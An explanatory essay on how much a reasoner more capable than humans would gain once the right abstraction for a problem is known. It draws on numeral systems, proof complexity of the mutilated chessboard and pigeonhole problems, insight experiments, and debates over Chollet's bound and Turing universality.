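# How much does greater intelligence add once the right abstraction is known?

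## What is the question, and who disagrees about it?

An abstraction represents a problem by keeping what matters for solving it and dropping the rest. A subway map, for example, keeps the order of the stations and the connections between lines but drops the distances and the streets. Many problems become far easier once someone finds a good abstraction for them. AI researchers, philosophers and forecasters disagree about how much better than people a reasoner more capable than any human would do on a problem for which people already have the right abstraction. Some think the gain would be small on most problems, and expect that AI systems will never be as far above people as people are above dogs. Others see nothing special about the human level and expect the gains to continue well past it.

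Arithmetic gives a simple case. ThatsMaths' *Cumbersome Calculations in Ancient Rome* (2019), a post on a mathematics blog, multiplies LXXXVI by XLI (86 × 41 = 3,526). The method is to rewrite XLI in purely additive form as XXXXI, multiply each letter of one number by each letter of the other using a table, and add the results. With six letters in one number and five in the other, this takes thirty small products, and the total must then be simplified (twelve Cs, for instance, become MCC). In Arabic numerals, a digit's position carries information that Roman numerals spell out letter by letter, so the same multiplication takes four single-digit products and a short addition.

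The example is a little unfair to the Romans. According to World History Commons' *History of Pre-Modern Math*, nobody did arithmetic with Roman numerals. People calculated by moving counters on a board, with methods much like modern long multiplication, and used the numerals to write down the result. In *Modeling ancient and modern arithmetic practices*, Schlimm and Neth (2008) modelled the elementary steps of addition and multiplication with Roman and Arabic numerals. They concluded that the two systems are computationally similar, though they acknowledge that many dispute this. On their account, how much work a calculation takes depends on the notation, the procedure and the physical aids together. This is a good reason to define a *reasoner* as a person, a group of people or an AI system that solves problems, together with the tools it uses, so that a Roman clerk is a stronger reasoner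 with a counting board than without one.

### What a cleverer calculator gains

Suppose everyone has Arabic numerals and one human calculator is much cleverer than the rest. She saves a few seconds on 86 times 41. Her gain on longer numbers depends on the *problem size* n, which measures how large an instance is. Here n is the number of digits in each factor. Schoolbook multiplication pairs every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so the work grows as n². If she works a hundred times as fast as her colleagues, she can multiply numbers with ten times as many digits in the same time, because 10² = 100. That factor of ten is her *size gain*, which is how much larger an instance a stronger reasoner can solve with the same time and resources.

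Her *outcome gain* is a separate measure of how much better the results are, in wins, money, accuracy or discoveries, when the stronger reasoner does the work. A shopkeeper who hires her to total the bills gets the same correct totals as before, so the outcome gain is close to zero. For a code-breaker with a deadline, the same speed might determine whether the code is broken in time.

Size gain and outcome gain both start from a named problem, so neither requires a single scale of intelligence. Several writers deny that such a scale exists. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has written that the economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, from Notes from the Circus, quotes the remark and answers that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in quantities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026),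 in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI systems to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman ones in others. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, question whether even humans are truly general. If these writers are right, "more capable than any human" means little until someone names the kind of problem.

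Two further terms distinguish what is possible in principle from what is possible in practice. A problem is *computable* if some step-by-step procedure solves it, given unlimited time and memory. It is *tractable* if a reasoner can solve it with the time and memory actually available. Multiplying two prime numbers of several hundred digits each is both. Recovering the two primes from their product is computable, since one can try every possible divisor, but no publicly known method lets ordinary computers do it efficiently. *Numbers as Data Structures* (2011) objects to the usual statement of this difficulty, arguing that the representation of the number is central to the problem. The objection has some merit, since a number written as a list of its prime factors needs no factoring. But adding two numbers in that form is laborious, so an abstraction that is right for one task can be quite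 wrong for a closely related one.

### Four ways of being more capable

One reasoner can surpass another in speed, in memory, in search skill, or in finding new abstractions.

Speed means taking the same steps in less time. Running many copies in parallel mostly counts as speed. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Ramez Naam reviews experiments with groups of AI agents and finds that extra agents solve many problems faster but help much less on harder problems, where the gains often diminish very quickly. He notes that there is less experimental data than he would like.

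Memory covers both how much a reasoner stores and how much it can consider at once. A library mainly improves storage.

Search skill is the ability to choose which possibilities to try within a given representation. Two chess players see the same board and follow the same rules, but the stronger one wastes less time considering bad moves. Factoring leaves a great deal of room for this skill, but long multiplication leaves none because the procedure fixes every step.

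Finding new abstractions is what the inventors of place value did, as opposed to everyone who has used it since.

The question of what a reasoner gains once it has the right abstraction is about speed, memory and search skill, because it assumes that somebody has already invented the abstraction. But invention still matters, because nobody can be sure that a better abstraction won't be found. Multiplication is an example. ThatsMaths notes that Hindu-Arabic numerals became dominant in the sixteenth century, and for centuries afterwards multiplying two n-digit numbers seemed to take about n² steps. In 1960 the Russian mathematician Anatoly Karatsuba found a faster way. His method splits each number into a high half and a low half, so that the product is (aB + b)(cB + d), where B is a power of ten. The schoolbook method needs four half-length products, ac, ad, bc and bd. Karatsuba's needs only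 ac, bd and (a + b)(c + d), because subtracting ac and bd from the last of these gives the middle term, ad + bc. *Numbers as Data Structures* reports that the work grows as n^1.585 when the method is applied repeatedly to the halves. For thousand-digit numbers that is roughly 57,000 steps instead of a million, ignoring constant factors. With Karatsuba's method, someone who calculates a hundred times as fast can multiply numbers about 18 times as long in the same time, compared with 10 times as long using the schoolbook method.

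Karatsuba's discovery can be described both as a better procedure within the old numerals and as a new way of seeing a product. This makes it harder to argue that machines could be very good at search yet unable to come up with new ideas, because a good enough search through procedures may turn up the new idea.

### The sceptical argument and the case against it

The argument that greater intelligence adds little has four steps. It relies on the notion of *remaining search*, the work a reasoner still has to do in trying possibilities after adopting the right abstraction.

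1. People and machines can compute the same things. Whatever a computer works out by a step-by-step procedure, a patient person with enough paper could work out too.
2. The right abstraction removes most of the work. Once people have it, they can teach it to schoolchildren, and an advantage that once belonged to a genius belongs to everyone.
3. What remains is either routine or hard for everyone. People already hand the routine part to ordinary computers. On the hard part the work multiplies with every element added to the problem, so that even an enormous advantage in speed buys only a slightly larger instance.
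4. So the gain beyond humans is small.

An opponent can grant that people and machines compute the same things and still argue that the gain beyond humans is large. A calculation that would take a person ten thousand years on paper is out of that person's reach, even if it is possible in theory. The right abstraction removes most of the work only where somebody has found it, and many scientific problems remain open because nobody has. Many problems also fall between routine and hopeless. In chess, for example, the remaining search is far too large to finish, but a better searcher still wins nearly every game. There is also no obvious reason why the limit of useful ability should be near the human level. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *why do people think humans are stupid* argues that slightly less clever hominids lived for millions of years without building a civilization, so humans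 may be about as stupid as a species can be and still build one. Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, calls it anthropocentric to count on a plateau at the human level. A reasoner with more speed, memory and search skill can use each to get more out of the others, and will probably find new abstractions sooner as well.

The evolutionary argument is the weaker part of that reply. If it is right, humans are near the floor, but it gives no evidence of how high the ceiling is, and the commenter admits to having no idea where the limits lie. The point about the middle ground is harder to answer. Much of the dispute depends on how many of the problems people care about fall there.

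Forecasters need the answer to judge how far AI progress will go once AI research is automated. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Tom Reed, 2026) observes that in almost the default story, general superintelligence arrives shortly afterward. That story depends on extra capability continuing to bring gains above the human level. If the returns shrink instead, self-improvement may fizzle out. Naam estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

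### Chollet's posts of March 2026

François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC puzzles, which test how well a person or a program copes with unfamiliar problems, gave the current statement of the sceptical view in March 2026. He made the argument in a series of posts on X, which the economics writer Noah Smith quotes at length on his blog Noahpinion. Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and rejects the idea that it is a quantity without an upper limit, like height. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) had similarly defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He compares raising this ratio to "making the ball rounder", which makes little difference once the ball is nearly a sphere. He grants that individual smart people have not quite reached the optimum, and that machines will have other advantages,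 such as greater processing speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he describes these advantages as "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools".

Chollet's argument needs both the claim about the optimum and the claim about tools. Being near the optimum limits how much more a reasoner can get out of each unit of experience, but not how much it can get in total. Similarly, an engine that turns 40 percent of its heat into motion can become at most two and a half times as efficient, but more power is available by adding engines. Chollet therefore needs the claim about tools to rule out a large machine advantage from speed and memory. The claim about the optimum also covers the invention of abstractions, which the four-step argument left out by taking the right abstraction as given. If people already form concepts nearly as efficiently as possible,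 machines will not be far better at inventing abstractions either. But the passages that Smith quotes give no figure for how close people are to the optimum, or for how much of the machine advantage tools supply, so both claims are conjectures as they stand.

In a 2017 essay excerpted in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet wrote "We are our tools" and argued that the environment, more than the brain, currently limits human intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded the same year in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. He proposed asking more generally how a cognitive system's power scales with added resources and further optimization. Morning Coffee accepts that much of human intelligence lies in culture and tools but draws the opposite lesson, that thousands of interacting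 AI agents could form a culture of their own.

Others reach conclusions close to Chollet's by considering the problems intelligence is applied to rather than the mind itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that on many real tasks people already do nearly as well as the randomness in the outcomes allows, and they predict that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting events such as elections. News India Times' *The AI Folks Don’t Seem to Understand Intelligence* argues that intelligence helps most where feedback is fast and clear, and that people apply it there first, so the remaining problems are ones where it helps less.

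Among the replies to the March posts, Alex Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* concedes that "10,000 IQ" is meaningless and that returns diminish near an optimum, but denies that there is a single optimum. According to the no free lunch theorem, a result about learning and search, no algorithm is best across all possible problems. Towell infers that human intelligence is near-optimal only for the kinds of problem that human ancestors faced. The theorem supports this less than he suggests, because it averages over every possible problem, including countless structureless ones that nobody would want to solve. His example of AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is better evidence. It succeeded after people with supercomputers had struggled for decades, which Towell attributes to its ability to relate thousands of interacting parts at once. He points out that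 a notebook can store five hundred variables, but its owner still has to think about them a few at a time. Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is itself a tool that people built and now use, in which case the disagreement is partly about whether a reasoner's tools count as part of the reasoner.

Smith is undecided about the ceiling. A year before Chollet's posts, he suggested that people may be close to the theoretical maximum in a few kinds of thinking. His example was the mathematician Terence Tao, who seems superhuman at mathematics but only fairly smart about where to have lunch. Smith still thinks machines could transform the economy, because their owners can copy them at will and because they could gather the small unwritten tricks that a factory's workers know only collectively. Chollet could accept both points without giving up his bound, but he and Smith conflict over what Smith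 calls "cloud laws". These are regularities that may exist and be too diffuse for any person to grasp or explain, but that a machine could exploit. Groups of people with ordinary tools would miss them, since collaborators have to share ideas in pieces small enough to explain. Smith's evidence is that people tried for decades to state the principles of human language without success, and AI systems now produce it fluently. He is so far guessing that economics or turbulence works the same way.

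## How much of the work does the right abstraction do?

According to the sceptical argument, the right abstraction removes most of the work. The best example is the mutilated chessboard, a puzzle the philosopher Max Black published in 1946. Removing two diagonally opposite corners from a board of 64 squares leaves 62. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover them all.

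Someone who tries to cover a chessboard with dominoes after two diagonally opposite corners have been removed will fail again and again without learning whether a better arrangement exists. The colours of the squares show that no arrangement works. Every domino covers one white square and one black square, so the 31 dominoes needed would cover 31 of each. But diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so removing two white corners leaves 30 white squares and 32 black ones.

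The abstraction keeps the colour of each square and drops its position. It leaves almost no search, only two counts and a comparison, and the argument is just as short for a board with a million squares.

### The puzzle without the colours

A program given no information about colours has to treat the puzzle as a set of yes-or-no questions. A domino can lie in 108 places on the reduced board, and each place either holds one or doesn't, which gives about 3 × 10³² combinations. Programs called SAT solvers search such spaces, usually far faster than by trying every combination. They work on *clauses*, which are lists of statements where at least one must be true. In *"Planar" Tautologies, Hard for Resolution*, Dantchev and Riis give each square up to four statements, one for each direction its domino could point. For a square with four statements, one clause requires at least one to be true,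 and six more forbid each pair from being true together.

The reasoning of most SAT solvers amounts to a single rule, called *resolution*. The rule derives "A or B" from "A or v" and "B or not v", since v is either true or false. To prove that a puzzle has no solution, a solver applies the rule until it reaches a clause with no alternatives left.

John McCarthy proposed the mutilated chessboard problem in 1964 as a hard problem for automated provers. Its difficulty for resolution remained an open question for decades, according to Dantchev's *On Resolution Complexity of Matching Principles*. Dantchev and Riis then proved that, on a board with 2n squares to a side, every resolution proof has size at least 2^(cn) for some positive constant c. Alekhnovich (2004), in *Mutilated chessboard problem is exponentially hard for resolution*, independently proved a weaker exponential bound, with the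 square root of n in place of n.

Dantchev and Riis prove their bound by treating resolution as a game between a Prover and an Adversary. The Prover asks whether a domino covers a given pair of squares, and the Adversary, who pretends that a covering exists, answers yes or no. The Prover may forget answers to save memory, and she wins when the answers she remembers contradict one of the clauses. The Adversary tries to keep the area where the contradiction could be as large as possible. Each answer shrinks that area by at most a constant factor, so at some point it takes up a sizeable part of the board but less than half. The border of an area that size is proportional in length to the side of the board, and the Prover must remember answers about a similar number of places. Because the Adversary fixes some of his answers at random beforehand, any such set of remembered answers fits only an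 exponentially small share of possible games. To win every game, the Prover therefore needs exponentially many such sets.

The bound applies to the shortest possible proof, so even a solver that never made a wasted move would have to write out a proof at least that long. In *Apply All, Prove Once*, Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026) ran the solver Kissat on a 20-by-20 board and got a proof of more than 65 million clauses. Someone who thinks of the colours only needs to compare 200 squares of one colour with 198 of the other.

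Dantchev and Riis note that small branching programs, which are flow charts of questions, can find the contradiction in any claimed covering, so the puzzle itself is not hard in this sense. The difficulty comes from the language of resolution, whose clauses can describe individual dominoes but cannot compactly express a count.

### People without the colours

Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon gave people the puzzle for *In Search of Insight* (1990). Some had a blank grid, some had a coloured board, and others had a grid with words written in alternate squares, either "black" and "pink" or "bread" and "butter". The people with blank grids took about twice as long as those with "bread" and "butter", and needed more hints. One graduate student in chemical engineering worked for 18 hours and filled 61 pages of a notebook without solving the puzzle.

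The words only drew the subjects' attention to the way the squares alternate, which they could have worked out from the grid. This favours the sceptic, since a simple hint helped the subjects more than many hours of effort, though choosing the hint took experimenters who already knew the answer.

Kaplan and Simon thought that successful solvers look for what stays the same across their failed attempts. On the mutilated checkerboard, for example, the last two uncovered squares are always the same colour. It is less clear how far this strategy extends, because for many other insight puzzles nobody has said which constant feature would reveal the solution.

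### Richer languages for proofs

A machine can also avoid the exponential bound if it can use a richer proof language. Heule, Kiesl and Biere (2019), in *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards*, accept that automated methods have trouble discovering the colouring abstraction, and offer another short argument that is much easier to compute. It uses a proof system called PR (propagation redundancy), which lets a solver rule out a pattern if every covering that contains it can be rearranged into one that does not. For instance, two upright dominoes side by side fill the same four squares as two horizontal ones, so the solver can forbid one of the two arrangements and still find a covering if one exists. A problem can evidently have more than one right abstraction, and the best one for a program may not be the best one for a person, since few people would choose this argument over the colouring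 one.

Bryant and colleagues encode a version of the colour argument in a form the solver can use. They scan the board column by column. At each edge between columns, they count the crossing dominoes whose left half is on white and subtract the number whose left half is on black. The first column lacks a white square, so the difference at its right edge must be −1. Every full column has as many white squares as black ones, so the difference is the same at both its edges. But the last column also lacks a white square, and it can be filled only if the difference at its left edge is +1. A program needs to store only the remainder after dividing the difference by 3, because −1 and +1 leave different remainders.

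These counters are new variables, which the proof defines in terms of the old ones. Earlier work, including *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (Bryant and Heule, 2021), had handled boards with up to 128 squares to a side by using decision diagrams, which store many combinations compactly. But all the earlier methods needed more than a million clauses, in the standard proof format, once a side reached 50 squares. With counters written directly into the proof, the side can reach 140 squares before the proof passes a million clauses. Bryant and colleagues then allowed a fact to be proved once for a small tile of the board and reused for other tiles, which raises the limit to 384. From a side of about 380 squares, the proof that the puzzle is impossible has fewer clauses than the statement of the puzzle.

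People, not the solver, chose the counters, realized that remainders were enough, and decided how to divide the board. Bryant and colleagues leave to future work a solver that can spot a repeated pattern and turn it into a reusable lemma by itself.

### The pigeonhole principle

The pigeonhole principle provides a simpler and more exact example, related to the chessboard result. It states that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. One can encode this for a SAT solver with one variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. Armin Haken proved in *The Intractability of Resolution* (1985) that the shortest resolution proof of the principle grows exponentially with n.

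Nine years earlier, Stephen Cook had already found a way to keep the proof short, in *A Short Proof of the Pigeon Hole Principle Using Extended Resolution* (1976). Extended resolution is resolution with one addition, the freedom to introduce a new variable as an abbreviation for an expression in the old ones. Suppose that n + 1 pigeons did fit into n holes. Send the last pigeon away, and if another pigeon occupies the last hole, move it into the hole that has just become free. Now n pigeons fit into n − 1 holes. In symbols, let p(i, j) mean that pigeon i sits in hole j. Cook's new variable q(i, j) means that pigeon i sits in hole j after the move, and he defines it as

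q(i, j) = p(i, j) or [p(i, n) and p(n + 1, j)].

The q's satisfy the same rules as the p's, with one pigeon and one hole fewer. Repeating this reduction eventually puts two pigeons in a single hole, which is impossible. Each reduction takes on the order of n³ steps, and there are about n reductions, so the whole proof takes on the order of n⁴ steps.

Each new variable abbreviates something the old variables can already express, so it adds no information. The new variables save work because the proof can use an abbreviation without spelling it out. Each q contains three p's, and each variable of the next round contains three q's. After twenty rounds, one abbreviation stands for an expression with about 3.5 billion entries.

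Cook's result is about the length of the finished proof, not the difficulty of finding it. A reasoner who has only the rules of extended resolution can define new variables without limit, and nearly all of them are useless. The right definition reduces the search for a proof, but finding that definition can take much of the search it saves. So the pigeonhole results support the sceptic's claim about people who already have the abstraction, but they don't show how much better a stronger reasoner would be at finding it.

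### How much shorter can a proof become?

Savings can also grow faster than exponentially. Bryant and colleagues give an example from graph colouring, where no two linked points may have the same colour. Jan Mycielski's construction produces a series of networks that contain no triangles, yet each needs one more colour than the one before. The usual proof of this claim for each network relies several times on the same claim for a smaller one. If a program writes out every repetition, the proof's length grows like a factorial (1 × 2 × 3 and so on), but if it proves the claim once at each level and reuses it, the proof grows only a little faster than the description of the network. For the largest network they tried, reuse cut the proof from 1.65 million steps to about 248,000.

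The philosopher George Boolos found a far more extreme case in *A Curious Inference* (1987). He used a function f with three rules:

- f(n, 1) = 2
- f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
- f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))

With n = 1, the function f(n, x) doubles x. With n = 2, it gives 2 to the power x, and with n = 3, it gives a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. A tower of five twos is a number with 19,729 digits. Two further premises are that 1 has a property D, and that whenever a number has D, the next number has it too. The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D.

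Most readers see at once that the conclusion follows, because D holds for 1 and so for every whole number, and f(5, 5) is a whole number. That reasoning quantifies over properties or sets of numbers, which second-order logic permits and first-order logic does not. Boolos showed that a second-order derivation takes about a page. In a standard first-order system, every derivation has more symbols than the value of an exponential tower of 65,536 twos, a difference that no gain in speed or memory could make up for.

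Boolos built the example to make the difference enormous, and nobody has shown that gaps this large are common in problems people want to solve. Still, his result makes it harder to argue that abstractions must run out. Kurt Gödel had stated in 1936 that each step up to a higher order of logic makes some proofs dramatically shorter, so there is no final language in which every proof is as short as possible. Neither Boolos nor Gödel established whether steps beyond those people already use would shorten anything useful.

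### What the abstraction leaves over

All these examples are impossibility proofs that one good idea nearly completes, so they are the most favorable cases for the claim that the right abstraction removes most of the work. The claim looks weaker when we sort problems by how much work remains after we have the abstraction.

Once the right abstraction is known, the chessboard problem leaves almost no work, and long multiplication leaves only routine steps. Even for the chessboard, however, the amount left depends on the exact question, because an abstraction that settles one problem may be only a first step in a similar one. Suppose we remove the two black neighbours of a white corner and two white squares elsewhere. The board then has 30 squares of each colour, so the colour count doesn't rule out a tiling by dominoes, but no domino can cover the isolated corner. Deciding such cases in general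 requires treating the tiling as a problem of pairing white squares with neighbouring black ones, for which efficient procedures exist.

In chess and route planning, a large search remains even with the right abstraction. The rules of chess fit on a page and represent the game perfectly, but they don't indicate which move is good. A planner who wants the shortest round trip through a set of cities needs only the distances between them, but twenty cities still allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ different round trips. Good methods avoid checking most of these, which the table of distances alone doesn't make possible.

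A chessboard puzzle lets us measure how much the right abstraction helps a solver. The puzzle is to colour an n × n board with n colours so that no two squares a queen's move apart have the same colour. This is impossible for boards of side 8, 9 and 10. In any valid colouring, the n squares in a row all have different colours, so by the pigeonhole principle every colour must appear in that row. The same is true of every column and the two long diagonals. SAT solvers cannot easily derive this fact, so Bryant and colleagues added it, with a proof that uses new variables much as Cook's does. They then timed the solver CaDiCaL with and without the added facts. In both cases they first fixed the colours on one diagonal, so that the solver would not recheck the same colouring with the colours renamed.

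| Side of board | Time without the pigeonhole facts | Time with them | Size of the proof of those facts | Size of the whole proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.7 s | 0.01 s | 5,126 | 8,017 |
| 9 | 801 s | 0.26 s | 7,198 | 29,147 |
| 10 | more than 3,600 s | 12.5 s | 9,773 | 403,613 |

The abstraction removes most of the original work on all three boards. At side 9, the added facts make the solver about 3,000 times as fast. But the remaining search still takes nearly fifty times as long at side 10 as at side 9. The proof of the pigeonhole facts makes up almost two-thirds of the whole proof at side 8 but only about 2 percent at side 10, where nearly all the remaining work is search.

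Meteorologists know the equations that govern the motion of air well enough to compute forecasts from them, but they lack some of the data they need. They cannot measure the temperature, pressure and wind everywhere, and small errors in the starting state grow as the forecast runs. A better reasoner could extract more from the same measurements, though it could not recover details that left no trace in them. The equations also require an enormous amount of calculation, which can limit the same forecast. More computing power helps with the calculation, but filling the gaps in the data requires more instruments.

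### Dirac's remark

A correct abstraction can leave most of the work undone. In *Quantum Mechanics of Many-Electron Systems* (1929), the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that physicists completely knew the laws underlying a large part of physics and the whole of chemistry, but that applying them exactly leads to "equations much too complicated to be soluble".

The trouble is that the wave function, which describes a molecule's electrons in quantum mechanics, depends on three coordinates for every electron. A water molecule has ten electrons, so its wave function has thirty coordinates. Storing that function at only ten values of each coordinate would take 10³⁰ numbers. Dirac therefore called for approximate methods that would explain the main features of complex atoms without too much computation.

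Chemists have worked on such methods ever since. One of the most successful began in 1964, when Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the density of the electrons in space determines a molecule's lowest energy. The density depends on only three coordinates, no matter how many electrons there are. But the proof does not include a usable formula for calculating the energy from the density, so chemists rely on approximations and have to learn where each one fails.

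Dirac's case counts against the claim that the right abstraction removes most of the work. By 1929 physicists had a correct, published abstraction, yet most of the work in theoretical chemistry remained to be done. A sceptic could reply that the wave function was the wrong abstraction for calculation and that the density is closer to the right one. But if an abstraction counts as right only when it leaves little work, the claim is true by definition and predicts nothing. We would then need to know how many problems have such an abstraction and whether people have already found it. People have found one for the chessboard, but for the behaviour of large molecules chemists have a series of partial abstractions, each of which removes some of the work and introduces some error.

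### When does a reasoner "know" an abstraction?

The phrase "once the right abstraction is known" raises another difficulty, because an abstraction may be in print, and a reasoner may even have learned it, without the reasoner seeing that it fits the case at hand. Nearly all of Kaplan and Simon's subjects must have known that the colours on a chessboard alternate, but it did not occur to them that this mattered. Chess players solve the puzzle more often than other people do and report less of a feeling of sudden insight, presumably because they have the colours of the squares in mind from the start.

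Karl Duncker's box problem shows the same effect. The task is to fix a candle to a wall so that it burns normally, using only the candle, some matches and a box of tacks. The solution is to tack the box to the wall and stand the candle in it. Kaplan (1988), in *AHA!*, compares a computer model of the problem with results from two earlier experiments, whose subjects all knew that a box can hold things up. In Duncker's own experiment, every subject solved the problem when the tacks lay outside the box, but only 42.9 percent did when the tacks were in it. That percentage matches three out of seven, so the group may have been very small. Sam Glucksberg and Robert Weisberg found a similar result using a picture of the tacks in their box. When every object in the picture was labeled, including the box, all the subjects solved the problem and 95 percent used the box in their first solution. With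 no labels, 85 percent solved it and 65 percent used the box in their first solution. With only the label "TACKS", the figures fell to 77.1 and 54.3 percent.

In the queen puzzle, this kind of recognition has a formal counterpart. In the proof format that Bryant and colleagues devised, a lemma has empty slots, and anyone who applies it must list which of the problem's variables goes into each slot. On the 10-by-10 board, the pigeonhole lemma has 100 slots, and the proof applies it 22 times, once for each row, column and long diagonal. A computer can check such a list quickly, but somebody first had to see that a row of squares and a set of colours are related in the same way as pigeons and holes.

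People can learn an abstraction without learning to recognise every case it fits. A schoolchild can learn the pigeonhole principle in a minute, but professional mathematicians still find new uses for it. There are also far more published abstractions than any one person can learn, and a specialist in one field may never come across the theorem from another that would solve her problem. A reasoner able to test a large share of them against each new problem could therefore gain a good deal from abstractions already in print. The four-step argument leaves out this gain because it rests on the assumption that once an abstraction is published, everyone has it.

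## Does universal computation put people and machines on a level?

The sceptical argument starts from the claim that people and machines can compute the same things. This is correct in a precise sense that the mathematician Alan Turing worked out in 1936, but people disagree about what follows from it.

Turing wanted to describe exactly what a clerk does when calculating by fixed rules with pencil and paper. His imaginary device, the *Turing machine*, has a tape of squares and a head that sits over one square at a time. At any moment it is in one of a fixed number of states. For each state and each symbol the head may find, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Here is a complete machine with two states:

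| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move right, halt |

On a tape of zeros, starting in state A, it writes four 1s and halts at its sixth step.

Turing then showed how to build a single machine, called a *universal* machine, that can imitate all the others. Its tape holds another machine's rule table and a copy of that machine's tape, and the universal machine looks up and carries out the rules one at a time. An ordinary computer is also universal if we ignore the limit on its memory, as is a person who can follow the rules and never runs out of paper. Even very simple systems can be universal, such as Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours.

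According to the *Church-Turing thesis*, a Turing machine can compute whatever any step-by-step procedure can compute. Nobody can prove this, because "step-by-step procedure" is an informal idea, but all serious attempts to make it precise have led to the same set of computable functions. If the thesis is right, a person with enough paper and time could reach any answer that a machine can reach by following a procedure. The thesis doesn't cover how much paper and time that would take, or who comes up with the procedure. It also doesn't settle whether everything a human mind does is computation, which is a further assumption.

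Turing also found a problem that no procedure solves. The *halting problem* is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a program H always gave the right answer, one could write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. If H's answer is yes, D runs forever, and if it is no, D stops. When D is given its own text, H's answer about D is therefore wrong either way, so H cannot exist. The theorem also applies to people, insofar as they reason by a fixed procedure. But it only rules out a single method that works for every program, and somebody may still find the answer for any particular one.

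### Three versions of the argument

The physicist David Deutsch gives the most ambitious version of the argument from universality in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if brains lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If brains lack something that no automation could supply, then part of the world is inexplicable, and Deutsch considers believing this no better than believing in the supernatural. He concludes that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained. He guesses that every true AI would be a person in this sense, and that there is no higher kind of understanding for it to reach.

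In a LessWrong post, DragonGod made a similar case about learning, arguing that the human brain is a universal learner. On this view, people can use paper or a computer when a concept is too large for their working memory, and they can learn to compute anything computable. Minds crossed a threshold somewhere between honeybees and people, and there is no second threshold above it. DragonGod therefore expects a superintelligence to resemble a very smart human with faster processing, a larger working memory and better recall. DragonGod doesn't claim that people are near the physical limits, since a brain runs on about 20 watts and a machine could use far more power, but expects the extra power to help only modestly because many useful kinds of thinking probably involve searches that grow exponentially.

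Thane Ruthenis, another LessWrong writer, agrees about the threshold but expects much larger gains beyond it. Ruthenis thinks a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. Universal computation lets a mind model any situation that mathematics can describe, but the mind also needs a way of planning that works with whatever model it has built. A person who had forgotten everything about tic-tac-toe, but was told the rules and given an hour to think, could work out that the centre square is a good one before playing a game. Ruthenis thinks an animal would have to learn this by trial and error.

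Ruthenis also thinks that people only just cleared the threshold, so they have about as little speed, memory and freedom from bias as a generally intelligent species can have. On this view, the gap in power between AI and people would be roughly like the gap between people and ants, though AI would not differ from people in kind as people do from ants. DragonGod and Ruthenis start from the same premise about universality and reach nearly opposite forecasts, so the premise does not determine the forecast.

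### Computing and explaining

Turing's theorem is about computing, but Deutsch and DragonGod draw conclusions about explaining and learning, and no theorem connects computing to either. Desktop computers were universal in Turing's sense for decades but couldn't explain anything. Deutsch accepts that computing and explaining are different, since he thinks AI will need a further jump to become an explainer.

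People can also compute without understanding. A patient child could carry out every step of a chess program by hand and play its moves without knowing why they are good. One LessWrong commenter made the same point about the Ackermann function, whose value at (5, 5) is far too long to write out. He wrote that he could probably compute that value with an infinite notebook and infinite time, but he wouldn't understand the result in the sense of being able to fit it into a picture of the world.

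Deutsch's reply to Rees also does not address explanations that are too long for any person to take in. Such an explanation need not be supernatural. A reasoner with a larger memory might understand it, while people could only run the calculation and read off the result. Deutsch would presumably count this as a shortage of memory, which computers can remedy. But Rees was asking about understanding, and if most of the explanation stays in the computer, it is doubtful that the computer's owner has understood anything.

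DragonGod's critics asked where universal learning begins. One asked whether the claim is true of people with IQs of 70, 80 and 90. Another said he knew people who would never understand decimal points however long they studied. If there is a sharp line within the human population, someone should be able to say roughly where it is. If there isn't, universal learning comes in degrees, and a machine could have more of it than the cleverest human. Nearly everyone can follow the rules of a Turing machine, but that only shows that nearly everyone is a universal computer, which the critics hadn't denied.

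A critic raised a related objection to Ruthenis. Programmers have long had universal machines and have combined them with planning methods that work, in principle, on any problem. The most general of these, a theoretical design called AIXI, plans using every computable model of its surroundings. The critic argued that such generality had brought little improvement in practice compared with better concepts, methods and stored knowledge, and inferred that computers, and probably many animals, crossed the threshold long ago. Ruthenis answered that general intelligence produces those concepts and methods in the first place. They did not resolve the disagreement, and testing would be hard-pressed to settle it, since Ruthenis concedes that it is very difficult to tell from outside whether a system below the superhuman level has general intelligence. That makes the property a poor guide for forecasters,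 whether or not the theory behind it is right.

### What "only speed" concedes

A universal machine needs unlimited memory, so strictly speaking no physical reasoner is universal. For any computer with a fixed memory, some programs are too big to run. Defenders of human universality reply that people can make more memory whenever they need it, but that takes time and materials, and a reasoner with more of both can run larger programs.

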